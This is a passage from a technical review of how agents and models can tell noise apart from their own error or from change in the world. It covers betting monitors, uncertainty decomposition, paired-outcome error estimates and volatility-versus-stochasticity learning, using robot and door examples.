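The monitors differ in what their bets can depend on. Score-based monitors use only the predicted probabilities and the score. Transition-wise monitors estimate the chance of every move separately in each state, so they can represent any error but need many visits to each state. Kurečka and colleagues' monitor spreads its wealth over 300 betting rules, and rules gain influence as they win. The rules can use any features the designer chooses.

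The researchers tested these monitors on 18 standard models of systems such as communication protocols, which they altered in nine ways, and on five grid worlds with wind that the model left out. Each run lasted up to 10,000 steps. When the model was right, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. The next table gives the share of wrong models that each monitor missed. It counts only runs in which a reference monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm.

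| Monitor | Missed, all tests | Missed, grid worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 300 rules, with position | Grid worlds only | Almost none |
| 300 rules, with predicted probabilities | 5.0% | Nearly half |
| Score-based, spherical score | 15.8% | 66% |
| Score-based, Brier score | No overall figure | 93% |
| Transition-wise | 21.5% | About 82% |

Henzinger and colleagues also use the spherical score, an alternative to the Brier score. Kurečka and colleagues report some of the grid-world results as ratios. The monitor with position detected nearly twice as many errors as the 300 rules with predicted probabilities, 3.0 times as many as the spherical score and 5.6 times as many as the transition-wise monitor. The first, second and last entries in that column follow from those ratios and the 66% of errors that the spherical score missed.

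Position helps because it shows *which* outcome occurred, not just how probable it was. The wind adds 0.2 to the probability of moving right, whatever the agent tries to do. A monitor that sees the old and new positions can therefore bet on rightward moves. Those bets gain on average after either action, so the errors no longer cancel.

The monitor that uses position as a feature also learns faster, because the wind is the same everywhere and a single betting rule can combine the evidence from all cells. The transition-wise monitor sees the positions too, but it has to learn about the wind separately in each cell. On a line of 13 cells, with an agent that went left nine times in ten, the transition-wise monitor needed about 2,100 steps, compared with 350 for the monitor that used position as a feature. An ideal monitor that knew the wind in advance needed 130.

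A suitable feature, such as whether the last image repeats, would also expose the frozen screen. Suppose the gambler's bet multiplies their wealth by 8.5 if the image repeats and by 0.5 otherwise. With 16 equally likely images, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. After two repeats in a row, a wealth of 1 grows to about 72, past the alarm level of 20.

In both examples, however, the designer chose a feature that suits the fault. Position is an obvious choice in a grid world with wind, but it would not help if steps failed only when the robot's battery was hot and the battery was hot equally often everywhere.

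### When the noise estimate absorbs the error

So far, the model's noise level was fixed before the fault occurred. Many models learn their noise level from their own errors, which can keep the alarm from going off at all. Suppose a model predicts a mean and sets its variance to its average squared error. Whatever caused the errors, the average squared error divided by the variance is then 1, which is the expected value of the NIS test for a correct model.

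*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026) shows that a network that learns its variance in this way counts systematic errors in its predicted mean as noise. The same flaw can make a curious agent subtract too much from its reward. At the sensor whose prediction is off by 1.5, the learned variance rises to 3.25. The NIS then falls from 3.25 to 1 and the average excess surprise falls to zero, although the prediction has not improved.

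Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the effect with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks had to learn a curve that swings rapidly between −1 and 1 on the left, where the noise is close to zero, and is smooth on the right, where the noise is much stronger. The ensemble failed to fit the rapid swings and estimated high noise there instead. An alarm based on excess surprise would treat those errors as expected.

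More flexible models can reduce the problem but not remove it. Jiménez and colleagues point out that training on limited data requires some regularisation, a deliberate preference for simpler solutions. A network that could represent the curve may therefore still smooth it out and include the difference in its noise estimate.

Some filters make this adjustment as they run. The filter in *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025), which locates moving devices by radio, rescales its noise estimates by a factor between 0.5 and 2 whenever the average NIS drifts from its theoretical value. *Uncertainty-Guided Live Measurement Sequencing for Fast SAR ADC Linearity Testing* (2025) treats a high NIS as a sign that the filter's model may not fully describe the electronic converter being tested. The filter then increases the uncertainty of its current estimate, which gives the next few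 measurements more influence. Both adjustments can improve the estimates, but they also bring the NIS back towards normal even though the model may still be wrong.

A designer can keep the evidence of a change by recording each adjustment to the sensor's estimated variance. If that estimate rises from 1 to 3.25, something has changed, even though the NIS looks normal again. The rise alone does not show whether the sensor became noisier or the prediction became worse.

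Measuring the noise without the model would settle that question. If the robot takes many readings of the same motionless object, their variance around their own average is 1, however wrong the model's prediction is. The remaining 2.25 must be model error. This works only if the robot can hold the situation still and the noise stays the same once movement resumes.

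## Can estimates of the model's own ignorance tell the difference?

An agent that cannot measure the noise directly can still compare predictions for the next observation if it has several candidate models. If the models all predict an even chance, the uncertainty looks like noise, but if they assign probabilities near 1 to conflicting outcomes, it looks like ignorance.

### Splitting the entropy

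The usual way to quantify this starts from the agent's overall prediction, which is the weighted average of its models' predictions. The entropy of that average splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each model's prediction + mutual information between model and outcome

Researchers read the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, because it is what would remain on average if the agent learned which model was right. They read the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, because it measures how much the outcome would reveal about which model is right. Suppose an agent has two equally weighted models of whether a door will open:

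| Probability of opening under each model | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The agent predicts 0.5 in both cases, so its Shannon surprise will be 1 bit whatever happens. But the split between random noise and the agent's own ignorance is almost opposite in the two cases. In the second, one attempt at the door would nearly settle which model is right.

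This mutual information equals the Bayesian surprise the agent expects from its next observation, and the agent can compute it before acting. A designer could use it to filter a surprise alarm by ignoring surprises where the mutual information is close to zero and investigating those where it is high.

### Models that share an error agree with each other

The split describes the agent's models, and it describes the world only if one of them is right. The next table compares the split with the true noise and the true mismatch, which is the KL divergence from the truth to the agent's prediction. In every row, all the candidate models make the same prediction.

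| Situation | Average entropy (read as noise) | Mutual information (read as ignorance) | True noise | True mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working screen with 16 images | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Broken door, all models predict 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Alternating coin, all models assume independent tosses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Screen frozen on one image | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The split is correct only for the working screen. For the alternating coin and the frozen screen, it counts all of the mismatch as noise. For the broken door, the mismatch appears in neither column, and the noise estimate is also too low. An alarm that ignored surprise wherever the mutual information was zero would miss all three errors.

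Jiménez and colleagues argue that this gap affects all the widely used methods. If the same kind of network is trained many times, each time on fresh data and from a new random start, the expected error has three parts: noise, bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the truth and the networks' average prediction, and variance is the scatter of their predictions around that average. Disagreement between models can measure only the variance, so the estimate of ignorance omits the bias, which can end up in the noise estimate instead.

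Ensembles don't capture all of the scatter either. Their members all train on the same data, so their disagreement leaves out how much the predictions would change with different data. To measure the missing scatter, Jiménez and colleagues returned to the curve that swings rapidly on the left and is noisy on the right. They drew 20 datasets from it and trained 10 networks on each, then compared the scatter in the predictions of all 200 networks with the scatter within an ordinary ensemble of 10.

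| Training points | Variance across 200 networks | Variance within the ensemble | Ensemble's average bias, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

With 100 data points, the ensemble's estimate of its own ignorance was about a sixth of the full variance and a third of the squared bias. More data reduced the estimate, but the squared bias was still more than twice as large.

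Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of a model's ignorance as lower bounds on what it has left to learn. That advice suits ensembles but not every method they tested. With 100 data points, two approximations to Bayesian inference gave variances about 50 and 100 times as high as the variance across the 200 networks, so an alarm based on either would have flagged almost everything.

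### How well the estimates separate in practice

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), the first large benchmark of the split, had discouraging results. It tested twelve methods on ImageNet photographs by measuring the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 if they put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. Some correlation was unavoidable because ambiguous images were also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounted for no more than 0.45.

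A high correlation between the two estimates does not always mean they have failed. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) used CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each photograph from the CIFAR-10 test set. Treating the share of people who chose each label as its true probability lets researchers calculate both the noise and the model's error. The two had a correlation of 0.87. If networks make most of their mistakes on pictures that people also find ambiguous, even perfect estimates of noise and error will rise and fall together.

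Comparing each estimate with the truth is more informative. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) does this using the inputs of 13 real datasets. The researchers generated the outcomes from random processes they had chosen, so they knew the noise at every input and could calculate which functions remained plausible after the training data. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true noise ranged from 0.42 to 0.86. The correlation for ignorance was lower, from 0.16 to 0.69, when the true value included the model's bias. Every method estimated ignorance better when the true value included only the spread of plausible functions, which fits the argument of Jiménez and colleagues.

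The estimates were less entangled than in the earlier benchmark. True noise and the true spread of plausible functions had a correlation of 0.42. For all but one of the methods listed, the correlation between the two estimates was between 0.33 and 0.57. The exception had a correlation of 1.00, so its two estimates ordered the inputs identically. But low entanglement did not guarantee accuracy, and the least entangled methods were not the best.

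Wizgall and colleagues also trained the methods on white wines and checked whether they estimated more ignorance for red wines. The best methods ranked a random red wine above a random white one 98% of the time, but so did a simple measure of distance from the training data. The researchers then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from that data. The best score fell to 67%, and the two methods that had done best in the main benchmark scored 53% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained on both kinds of wine still scored 95%, so it was possible to tell them apart. An alarm based on these estimates might go off for an observation with extreme values but not for an unfamiliar combination of ordinary ones.

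The test by Paplhám and colleagues is the most relevant to surprise alarms because it targets the mismatch between model and truth. They measure regret, a model's average error minus that of the best possible predictor. When error is measured by Shannon surprise, regret is the KL divergence from the truth to the model. On most of their datasets, ordering the images by total error or by regret gave similar results, so the data could not show whether a separate noise estimate helped. On two image collections the orders clearly differed, and there a method's two estimates together should have done much better than either alone. The median improvement was only 4% on one collection and 9% on the other, leaving gaps of 0.40 and 0.28 on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random.

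How well a method recognised unfamiliar images barely predicted how well it found regret. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings of the 14 methods on the two tasks had correlations of 0.04 to 0.18 under Shannon surprise.

Language models have a similar problem. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that when a question has several valid answers, the estimated uncertainty of correct responses rises and overlaps with that of wrong ones. Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect, because models often answered the same interpretation consistently. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) therefore estimates ambiguity from the possible meanings of the question instead of the model's answers, which also reflect gaps in the model's knowledge.

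### One outcome per situation cannot settle it

Better networks alone will not solve the problem, because noise and ignorance often look the same in the data. Suppose the robot works in a warehouse with 1,000 numbered doors. It tries each door once, and about half open, but the door numbers don't help predict which ones. Its model gives every door a 0.5 probability of opening.

Every door may have a faulty latch that works at random half the time, in which case the model is perfect. Or someone may have tossed a coin for each door beforehand and locked those that came up tails. A list of the locked doors would then predict every result, and the model contains none of that information.

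Both explanations give every possible sequence of 1,000 results the same probability, 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, so no calculation from those results can favour either one. Trying another million doors once each would not help. In both cases, the average surprise is 1 bit and the average excess surprise is zero.

An agent can choose between the explanations only by making a further assumption, such as that neighbouring doors tend to be alike. Bayesian models and ensembles make such assumptions, and their results depend on them. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) fitted several methods to a curve with both slow and rapid variation. Even with a large training set, an ensemble and a Gaussian process became confident in predictions that missed the rapid variation.

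A second attempt at each door breaks the tie:

| Result of two attempts at the same door | Faulty latches | Locked doors |
|---|---|---|
| Opens both times | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Opens once | 1/2 | 0 |
| Stays shut both times | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If ten doors each give the same result twice, faulty latches probably aren't the cause, because they would produce such a run only once in 1,024 times. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument about X-rays. A model may predict a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast either because the scans are truly ambiguous or because the model cannot distinguish two clear kinds of scan. Two independent doctors' opinions per scan are enough to show which is the case, but one is not.

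### Measuring the error with pairs

Pairs also make it possible to measure a model's error without estimating the noise. Let y₁ and y₂ be two independent readings from the same situation, with true mean μ, and let m be the model's prediction. Each reading differs from m by the model's error plus some noise. The model's error is the same in both readings, but the noise is independent, so it averages out when the two differences are multiplied:

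average of (y₁ − m)(y₂ − m) = (μ − m)²

The average product is 0 for the sensor whose noise has a variance of 4 and whose prediction is correct, and 2.25 for the sensor whose prediction is off by 1.5, regardless of the noise. Noise still increases the number of pairs needed for a precise average. A single product at the noisier sensor has a standard deviation of 4, so it takes 100 pairs to reduce the standard deviation of the average to 0.4.

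Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, prove a related result for models that learn to predict both readings together. They also show that if a designer has only one reading per situation and enters it twice, the model's estimate again includes all of the noise. This happens because the product in the formula is just the squared error when y₁ and y₂ are the same reading.

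The same calculation works for outcomes such as images if each possible outcome counts as 1 when it occurs and 0 otherwise. The products for all the outcomes add up, on average, to the sum of the squared errors in the model's probabilities. This sum is 0 for the working screen and the corridor, 0.32 for the broken door and 0.94 for the frozen screen. In a place the robot visits often, counting outcomes would reveal the same errors. Pairs are more useful when the robot meets thousands of different situations but sees each only twice.

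Johnson and colleagues go further and train a model to estimate its own error, so that it needs pairs only during training. The model learns to predict two outcomes from the same situation, and it may look at one while predicting the other. They call this "cheating". If the model already knows the true probabilities, looking doesn't help, so a well-trained model changes its prediction only when it is missing something. For an outcome y, the estimated squared error is:

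p(y) × [p(y after seeing y) − p(y)]

With faulty latches, seeing a door open once leaves the prediction at 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. With locked doors, the prediction rises to 1, so the estimate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. This is correct because the true probability at each door is 0 or 1, so the initial prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25.

Johnson and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, meaning that among situations the model treats alike, each pair of outcomes occurs as often as predicted. They tested the estimate on CIFAR-10H and on a harder version with extra labels and scrambled pixels. In the table, SNGP is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process.

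| Method | Estimated squared error | Actual squared error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network, trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP, trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, while its estimate of that error stayed the same. The two SNGP rows are the fairest comparison, because both networks were trained on two labels per image and only one learned which labels belonged together. That network predicted about as accurately as the other but estimated its own error far better.

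They also tried the idea on an agent that learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts. In each episode part of the ice was unsafe. The experts always knew where, but the agent could see the unsafe patch only half the time. Suppose there are two crossings and the agent gives each a probability of 0.5. If both are safe and the experts simply vary their route, seeing one expert's choice says nothing about the next expert's. If one crossing is unsafe, all the experts in that episode avoid it, so seeing one choice raises the probability of the same choice to 1. The agent's confidence in a route is the ratio of the two probabilities:

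confidence = p(y) / p(y after seeing y)

Confidence is 1 when both crossings are safe and 0.5 when one of them is unsafe. For a calibrated model, the chance of choosing something that no expert would do is at most 1 minus the average confidence. With that chance limited to 5% and the patch hidden, the agent rejected the risky shortcuts and took a safe way round.

Calibration is harder when there are many possible outcomes. In another test, a small language model answered questions about the digits of π. The bound on false statements usually held, but the confidence was sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases exceeded 10,000.

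*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) tested a similar ability. A small model was trained on questions whose answers were either fixed or sampled anew each time, and its training prompts sometimes repeated a question together with an answer. The model learned to copy that answer only when the question had a fixed answer. But each question included a bit that marked its type, and a real-world agent would not have that label.

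### More than two outcomes

Pairs of outcomes determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities, but not their whole distribution. Suppose half the doors in a warehouse open with probability 0.2 on each attempt and half with probability 0.8. In another warehouse, 64% of the doors open half the time, 18% always open and 18% never do. Two attempts at a random door both succeed with probability 0.34 in either warehouse, and every other result also has the same probability in both. Yet the average noise is 0.72 bits in the first warehouse and 0.64 in the second.

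Ahdritz and colleagues therefore generalise from pairs to any number of outcomes, k, from the same situation. Their predictor gives a mixture of possible probabilities instead of a single one. For the locked doors, the right mixture is half 0 and half 1, while for the faulty latches it is all 0.5. The predictor is "higher-order calibrated" if, among all the situations where it gives a certain mixture, the true probabilities occur in those proportions. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the average entropy of the probabilities in the mixture then equals the average true noise over those situations, without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise.

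The approximation improves slowly, with error shrinking in proportion to 1/√k, while the number of possible results grows quickly. Ignoring order, 16 images give 136 possible pairs but more than 3 million possible sets of ten. Small sets are enough for some purposes. For example, pairs suffice if you measure the noise in a yes-or-no outcome by 4p(1 − p) instead of Shannon entropy.

Ahdritz and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10H images into 100 groups by the network's top label and its confidence, then used the human labels to learn a mixture for each group. Their noise estimates became more accurate as k increased, and going beyond pairs clearly helped. The images with the highest share of ignorance mostly showed objects that people recognised easily, but at odd angles or in tight crops. Those with the highest share of noise were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures.

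The guarantee covers only the average of a group. In a group that mixes faulty latches with locked doors, the estimated noise can be right on average but wrong for every door. *Can we trust our models? (2026)* defends calibrated estimates on similar terms against the criticism by Jiménez and colleagues. It accepts that the spread of a calibrated mixture cannot include the model's bias, but argues that users can still trust such a model locally.

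### When two outcomes are not a fair pair

All these methods assume that the outcomes in a set are independent and come from the same situation. If a latch jams at random for a minute at a time, two attempts a second apart will nearly always have the same outcome. The robot would then mistake a random jam for something it could have learned in advance.

What the method classifies as noise also depends on which observations it treats as the same situation. With a pseudo-random screen, it reports ignorance if the generator restarts from the same seed before each observation, because the images match, but noise if the generator keeps running, because the images differ.

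Researchers can ask 50 people to label the same photograph, but Ahdritz and colleagues note that a patient's health outcome occurs only once. It is also hard for a robot to repeat an attempt under the same conditions, because the first attempt may move the door, drain the battery or change the view.

The robot's estimate of its own error also has to stay calibrated after training. Suppose the robot learned from pairs of attempts while every door worked, and correctly estimated that its error was close to zero. If a mechanism then fails, the estimate stays close to zero, because the robot computes it from the same model as before.

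## Can the pattern of surprises over time separate noise from change?

Comparing two outcomes from the same situation works only if nothing changes between them. Over a longer run of observations, change produces a different pattern from noise. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, give the example of a driver whose trip to work takes longer than usual. If a lorry broke down, the driver should keep to the same route, but if there are new roadworks, another route may be better. The driver can't tell which it was from one slow trip, but several slow days in a row suggest roadworks, while times that jump up and down suggest chance.

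Researchers who study learning call these two sources of surprise stochasticity and volatility. Stochasticity is the random scatter of outcomes when the state of the world is fixed, and volatility is how fast that state changes. Both make outcomes harder to predict, so both raise Shannon surprise. But a learner should give a new outcome less weight when stochasticity is high and more when volatility is high.

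### The same readings in a different order

Suppose a model predicts that a sensor will read 10 every time, with a fixed variance. These two rows contain the same eight readings:

| Source of the scatter | Readings | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly stochasticity | 9, 13, 14, 7, 12, 11, 6, 8 | −0.05 |
| Mostly volatility | 9, 7, 8, 6, 11, 12, 14, 13 | 0.58 |

Autocorrelation measures how closely each reading resembles the one before. Here it is calculated by multiplying each reading's difference from 10 by the next reading's difference, adding up the products and dividing by the sum of the squared differences. The two rows contain the same eight surprises, so an alarm that adds up or averages surprise gives the same result for both. The pattern is in the order of the errors and in their signs, and squaring removes the signs.

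The simplest mathematical description has a true value x that drifts and a reading o that adds noise:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

oₜ = xₜ + nₜ

The random step e has variance v, which is the volatility, and the noise n has variance s, which is the stochasticity. The steps and noise terms are all independent. If x starts from a known value, reading t has a variance of tv + s and a covariance of (t − 1)v with the reading before it. Autocorrelation is essentially covariance divided by variance. Piray and Daw (2024) explain in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans* that stochasticity lowers autocorrelation because it raises only the variance. Volatility raises both but has a stronger effect on the covariance.

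The changes between readings give a way to estimate both quantities. Each change equals eₜ + nₜ − nₜ₋₁, so its variance is v + 2s. Neighbouring changes have a covariance of −s, because noise that pushes one reading up makes the change before it larger and the change after it smaller. Therefore:

s = −(covariance of neighbouring changes)

v = variance of changes + 2 × (covariance of neighbouring changes)

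In the first row of readings, the average squared change is 17.3 and the average product of neighbouring changes is −8, which gives s = 8 and v = 1.3. The second row gives s = 1.5 and v = 2.7. Eight readings are too few for a reliable estimate, but the two formulas still tell the two rows apart.

### A correct filter leaves uncorrelated errors

A Kalman filter uses v and s to decide how far to move its estimate after each reading. The learning rate α is the fraction of the prediction error that it adds to the old estimate:

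α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

Here w is the variance that describes the filter's uncertainty about the true value after the last reading. Once the filter has settled, its learning rate depends only on the ratio of v to s:

| Volatility | Stochasticity | Variance of prediction errors | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3.19 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |

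If the filter's model is right, its prediction errors are uncorrelated. Otherwise, the last error would help predict the next one, and the filter could have used it to make a better prediction.

With a fixed learning rate a and errors of variance V, the correlation between neighbouring errors is (1 − a) − s/V. In the first row of the table, the right learning rate is 0.5, which gives a correlation of zero. A filter that learns too slowly (a = 0.1) lags behind the true value and makes several errors in the same direction, so the correlation is 0.63. A filter that learns too fast (a = 0.9) adjusts too much to noise, so its next error tends to be in the opposite direction and the correlation is −0.33.

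This check can find faults that average surprise misses. If the slow filter's designer sets its predicted variance to 3.68, the actual variance of its errors, the average normalised squared error is 1, as it would be for a correct filter, but the correlation is still 0.63. For the alternating coin, a model that always gives heads a probability of one half has an average excess surprise of zero, but its errors switch between +0.5 and −0.5, so their correlation is close to −1.

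The check also avoids mistaking pure noise for change, because the errors on a fair coin or a random screen are uncorrelated, however large they are. Among 100 such errors, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction, so an alarm set at 0.3 would rarely go off by accident in a single test. Repeated tests would still need a correction, because false alarms accumulate.

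### Learning both quantities at once

An agent rarely knows v and s in advance, and either may change. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, built a learner that estimates both while also tracking the true value. It uses a particle filter, which maintains many guesses at once:

1. Each guess, or particle, consists of a value for volatility and a value for stochasticity, and both can drift over time.
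2. Each particle runs its own Kalman filter with those two values.
3. After each outcome, particles that predicted it well gain weight and the others lose it.
4. The learner averages over the particles to get its estimates.

About 100 particles were enough for a good approximation. A large error initially favours particles with high volatility and particles with high stochasticity, because both predict widely scattered outcomes. Later outcomes distinguish them, because high-volatility particles predict that the next outcome will be near the latest one, while high-stochasticity particles predict that it will be near the older average.

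Evidence that noise caused the scatter therefore weakens the case for change, and vice versa. Statisticians call this explaining away. A learner that can represent only one of the two causes has to attribute all the scatter to it.

A simplified calculation shows the result. Start with v = 0.5 and s = 1, then triple one of them. Suppose a "blind" learner keeps the tripled quantity fixed at its old value and adjusts the other until it matches the variance of the changes between readings:

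| What triples | Correct learning rate | Blind learner's learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stochasticity | Falls from 0.50 to 0.33 | Rises from 0.50 to 0.84 |
| Volatility | Rises from 0.50 to 0.69 | Falls from 0.50 to 0.43 |

The learner that is blind to stochasticity adjusts in the wrong direction. When stochasticity triples, its estimate of volatility rises from 0.5 to 4.5, and it starts treating noise as change. Piray and Daw found the same reversal when they disabled either half of their full model. They point out that earlier models that track only volatility behave like the learner that is blind to stochasticity.

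### Simulations of older experiments

Piray and Daw used simulations of their model to explain behaviour that other researchers had already observed in experiments.

Two findings about conditioning had seemed to conflict. In one experiment, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock. Those that then heard a few tones without a shock learned faster when the shock later became stronger. The other finding is that when rewards stop, animals give up more slowly on a cue that had brought a reward half the time than on one that had brought it every time. In the simulations, the sudden omissions after a stable period raised estimated volatility, while steady unreliability mainly raised estimated stochasticity. A model that tracks only volatility predicts the opposite of the second finding.

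The model predicts that a learner that cannot detect volatility will learn more slowly after a change, when it should learn faster. Damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about rewards and threats, had this effect in rats. After the relationship between a light, a tone and food changed, healthy rats learned faster, but rats with amygdala damage learned more slowly. In monkeys, such damage disrupted learning more when a perfectly reliable rule reversed than when an unreliable one did. The model reproduces both results if volatility is fixed at a low value. This does not show that the amygdala computes volatility, and Piray and Daw accept that many of the individual results may have other explanations.

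They also propose that anxious people underestimate stochasticity and therefore mistake bad luck for change. When they fixed stochasticity at a low value, their model reproduced the finding, from a study of 44 people, that those with high social anxiety did worse than others mainly during stable periods. The model also predicts that anxious people have higher learning rates in general. Some larger studies support that prediction, but one of the main experiments the researchers simulated found no significant overall effect.

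### Direct tests in people

In the 2024 study, Piray and Daw tested whether people can separate volatility from stochasticity. They asked 223 participants to move a bucket to catch bags dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's wandering created the volatility, and wind that blew the bags off course created the stochasticity. Each participant played four rounds, one for each combination of high and low volatility and stochasticity. The researchers measured the learning rate from how far people moved the bucket after missing a bag.

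On average, participants learned faster when the bird wandered more and slower when the wind was stronger. But almost 30% of them adjusted the wrong way for wind, and 35% for the bird's movement. Participants also knew from the instructions that there were two separate sources of scatter, and an agent facing a new fault may not know this.

Pulcu and Browning found a weaker ability to separate noise from volatility in 70 people who chose between two shapes with varying wins and losses. Participants learned faster when volatility was high, but they did not respond consistently to noise. When volatility was low, extra noise even raised their learning rates. An ideal Bayesian observer separated the two using the same outcomes, so the outcomes contained enough information to do it. When the researchers made the observer's estimates of volatility and noise coarser, its behaviour resembled the participants'.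 A learner that estimates both quantities can therefore still confuse them if its estimates are too coarse.

The evidence on anxiety is mixed. Fang and Piray (2026) repeated the bird task with 2,532 people in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*. They classed 349 as blind to stochasticity and 315 as blind to volatility, while more than half fitted none of their three groups. People blind to stochasticity had more symptoms of anxiety and depression than those blind to volatility, who had more symptoms of gambling and other behavioural addictions. Across the whole sample, however, anxiety and depression were associated with a higher overall learning rate, not with a different response to stochasticity. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* reports that, in one experiment,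 more anxious people switched more often after losses when noise increased, but only while volatility was low.

### Which uncertainty is worth exploring?

*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) extends the distinction from learning to exploration. Suppose an agent can keep trying an uncertain option or give it up for a fixed salary. The option's total value is the salary at which the agent would be equally happy with either choice. Subtracting the reward the agent currently expects from the option leaves the exploration bonus, which is the value of what the agent could learn by trying it.

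Piray proves that, for a given uncertainty about the option's current value, more volatility never lowers this bonus and more stochasticity never raises it. Noisier readings cannot give an agent an advantage, because an agent with clean readings could always add noise to them. Volatility keeps making the value uncertain again, so the agent always has more to learn.

In simulations with four options that differed mainly in stochasticity, an agent using Piray's formula earned 74 units less reward than it would have by always choosing the best option. Two standard methods that treat all uncertainty alike fell short by 100 and 105 units, more than the 85 for an agent that never explored. These agents were given the true noise levels. In a separate simulation, agents had to estimate the noise levels themselves. One that did not account for stochasticity explored the noisy options 2.6 times as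 often as one that estimated both quantities, much the same mistake as a curious agent makes when it watches a noisy TV. No one has yet tested these predictions about exploration in people.

### One strange reading

Change can also happen all at once. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) gives the example of a bakery that hires a new pastry chef, which makes earlier experience of its pastries a poor guide. This kind of change, called a change-point, can at first look identical to an outlier, which is a single odd observation after which everything returns to normal.

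*Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (Shinohara, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which outliers and change-points initially look identical. Readings normally scattered around a hidden mean with a standard deviation of 10. Occasionally, a reading came from anywhere between 0 and 100 with equal probability. At a change-point, that reading became the new mean, but after an outlier the old mean remained.

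Suppose the mean has long been 30, change-points and outliers each have a 1% chance at every step, and the next reading is 80. From that reading alone, a change-point and an outlier are equally likely. If the following reading is 78, the odds are about 190 to 1 in favour of a change-point, and if it is 33, they are about the same in favour of an outlier. These odds allow for the chance that the second reading is itself a change-point or an outlier.

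If we knew that outliers were ten times as common as changes, the odds would be ten to one that the first strange reading was an outlier, but they would be the same for every such reading. We can distinguish an outlier from a change by a single reading only if the two tend to produce different values. For example, a broken sensor might report an impossible temperature.

After a large error, Shinohara and colleagues' agent prepares to assign more uncertainty to both its old estimate and its readings, but it waits for the next reading before making this adjustment. It applies the adjustment if that makes the new reading less surprising than an ordinary update would. When change-points and outliers each occurred at a rate of 1%, it applied the adjustment after 66% of change-points and 12% of outliers. The difference between its learning rates after the two kinds of event peaked one step after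 the event. For a standard adaptive Kalman filter, the difference peaked after four steps, even at the fastest setting.

Waiting made the agent slower to respond to real changes, and at the moment of a change-point it had the largest error of the three main methods. When change-points and outliers were rare, at 0.1% or 1% each, its overall error was still lower than that of the adaptive filter and two simpler versions of the agent, whatever their settings. At 5% each, the agent had to wait more often, so some settings of all three alternatives did better. A Bayesian method that knew the true event rates and noise level had a lower overall error than the agent at every rate, but it was less stable after outliers.

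That Bayesian method combines its explanations into a single estimate after each reading, so it does not keep "the mean is still 30" and "the mean is now 80" as separate possibilities. The simulations did not include a method that keeps them separate, but judging by the odds of 190 to 1, such a method would probably need only one more reading in a clear case.

A surprise alarm can also wait, for example by sounding only after several failures in a row. At the robot's door, which opens nine times in ten when it works and half the time when it is broken, the average number of attempts before an alarm would be:

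| Failures in a row needed | Working door (false alarm) | Broken door (correct alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 110 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 14 |

Each extra failure required before an alarm makes false alarms roughly ten times as rare but more than doubles the time the robot spends relying on a broken door. Waiting would not stop an alarm based on Shannon surprise from going off at the random screen.

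### When the pattern misleads

The formulas for v and s assume that the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the next. Gusts of wind, a warm sensor or a latch that jams for a minute at a time can break that assumption. Suppose the true value never moves, but the noise has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring readings. The formulas then give a stochasticity of 0.01 and a volatility of 0.18, which counts nearly all the noise as change.

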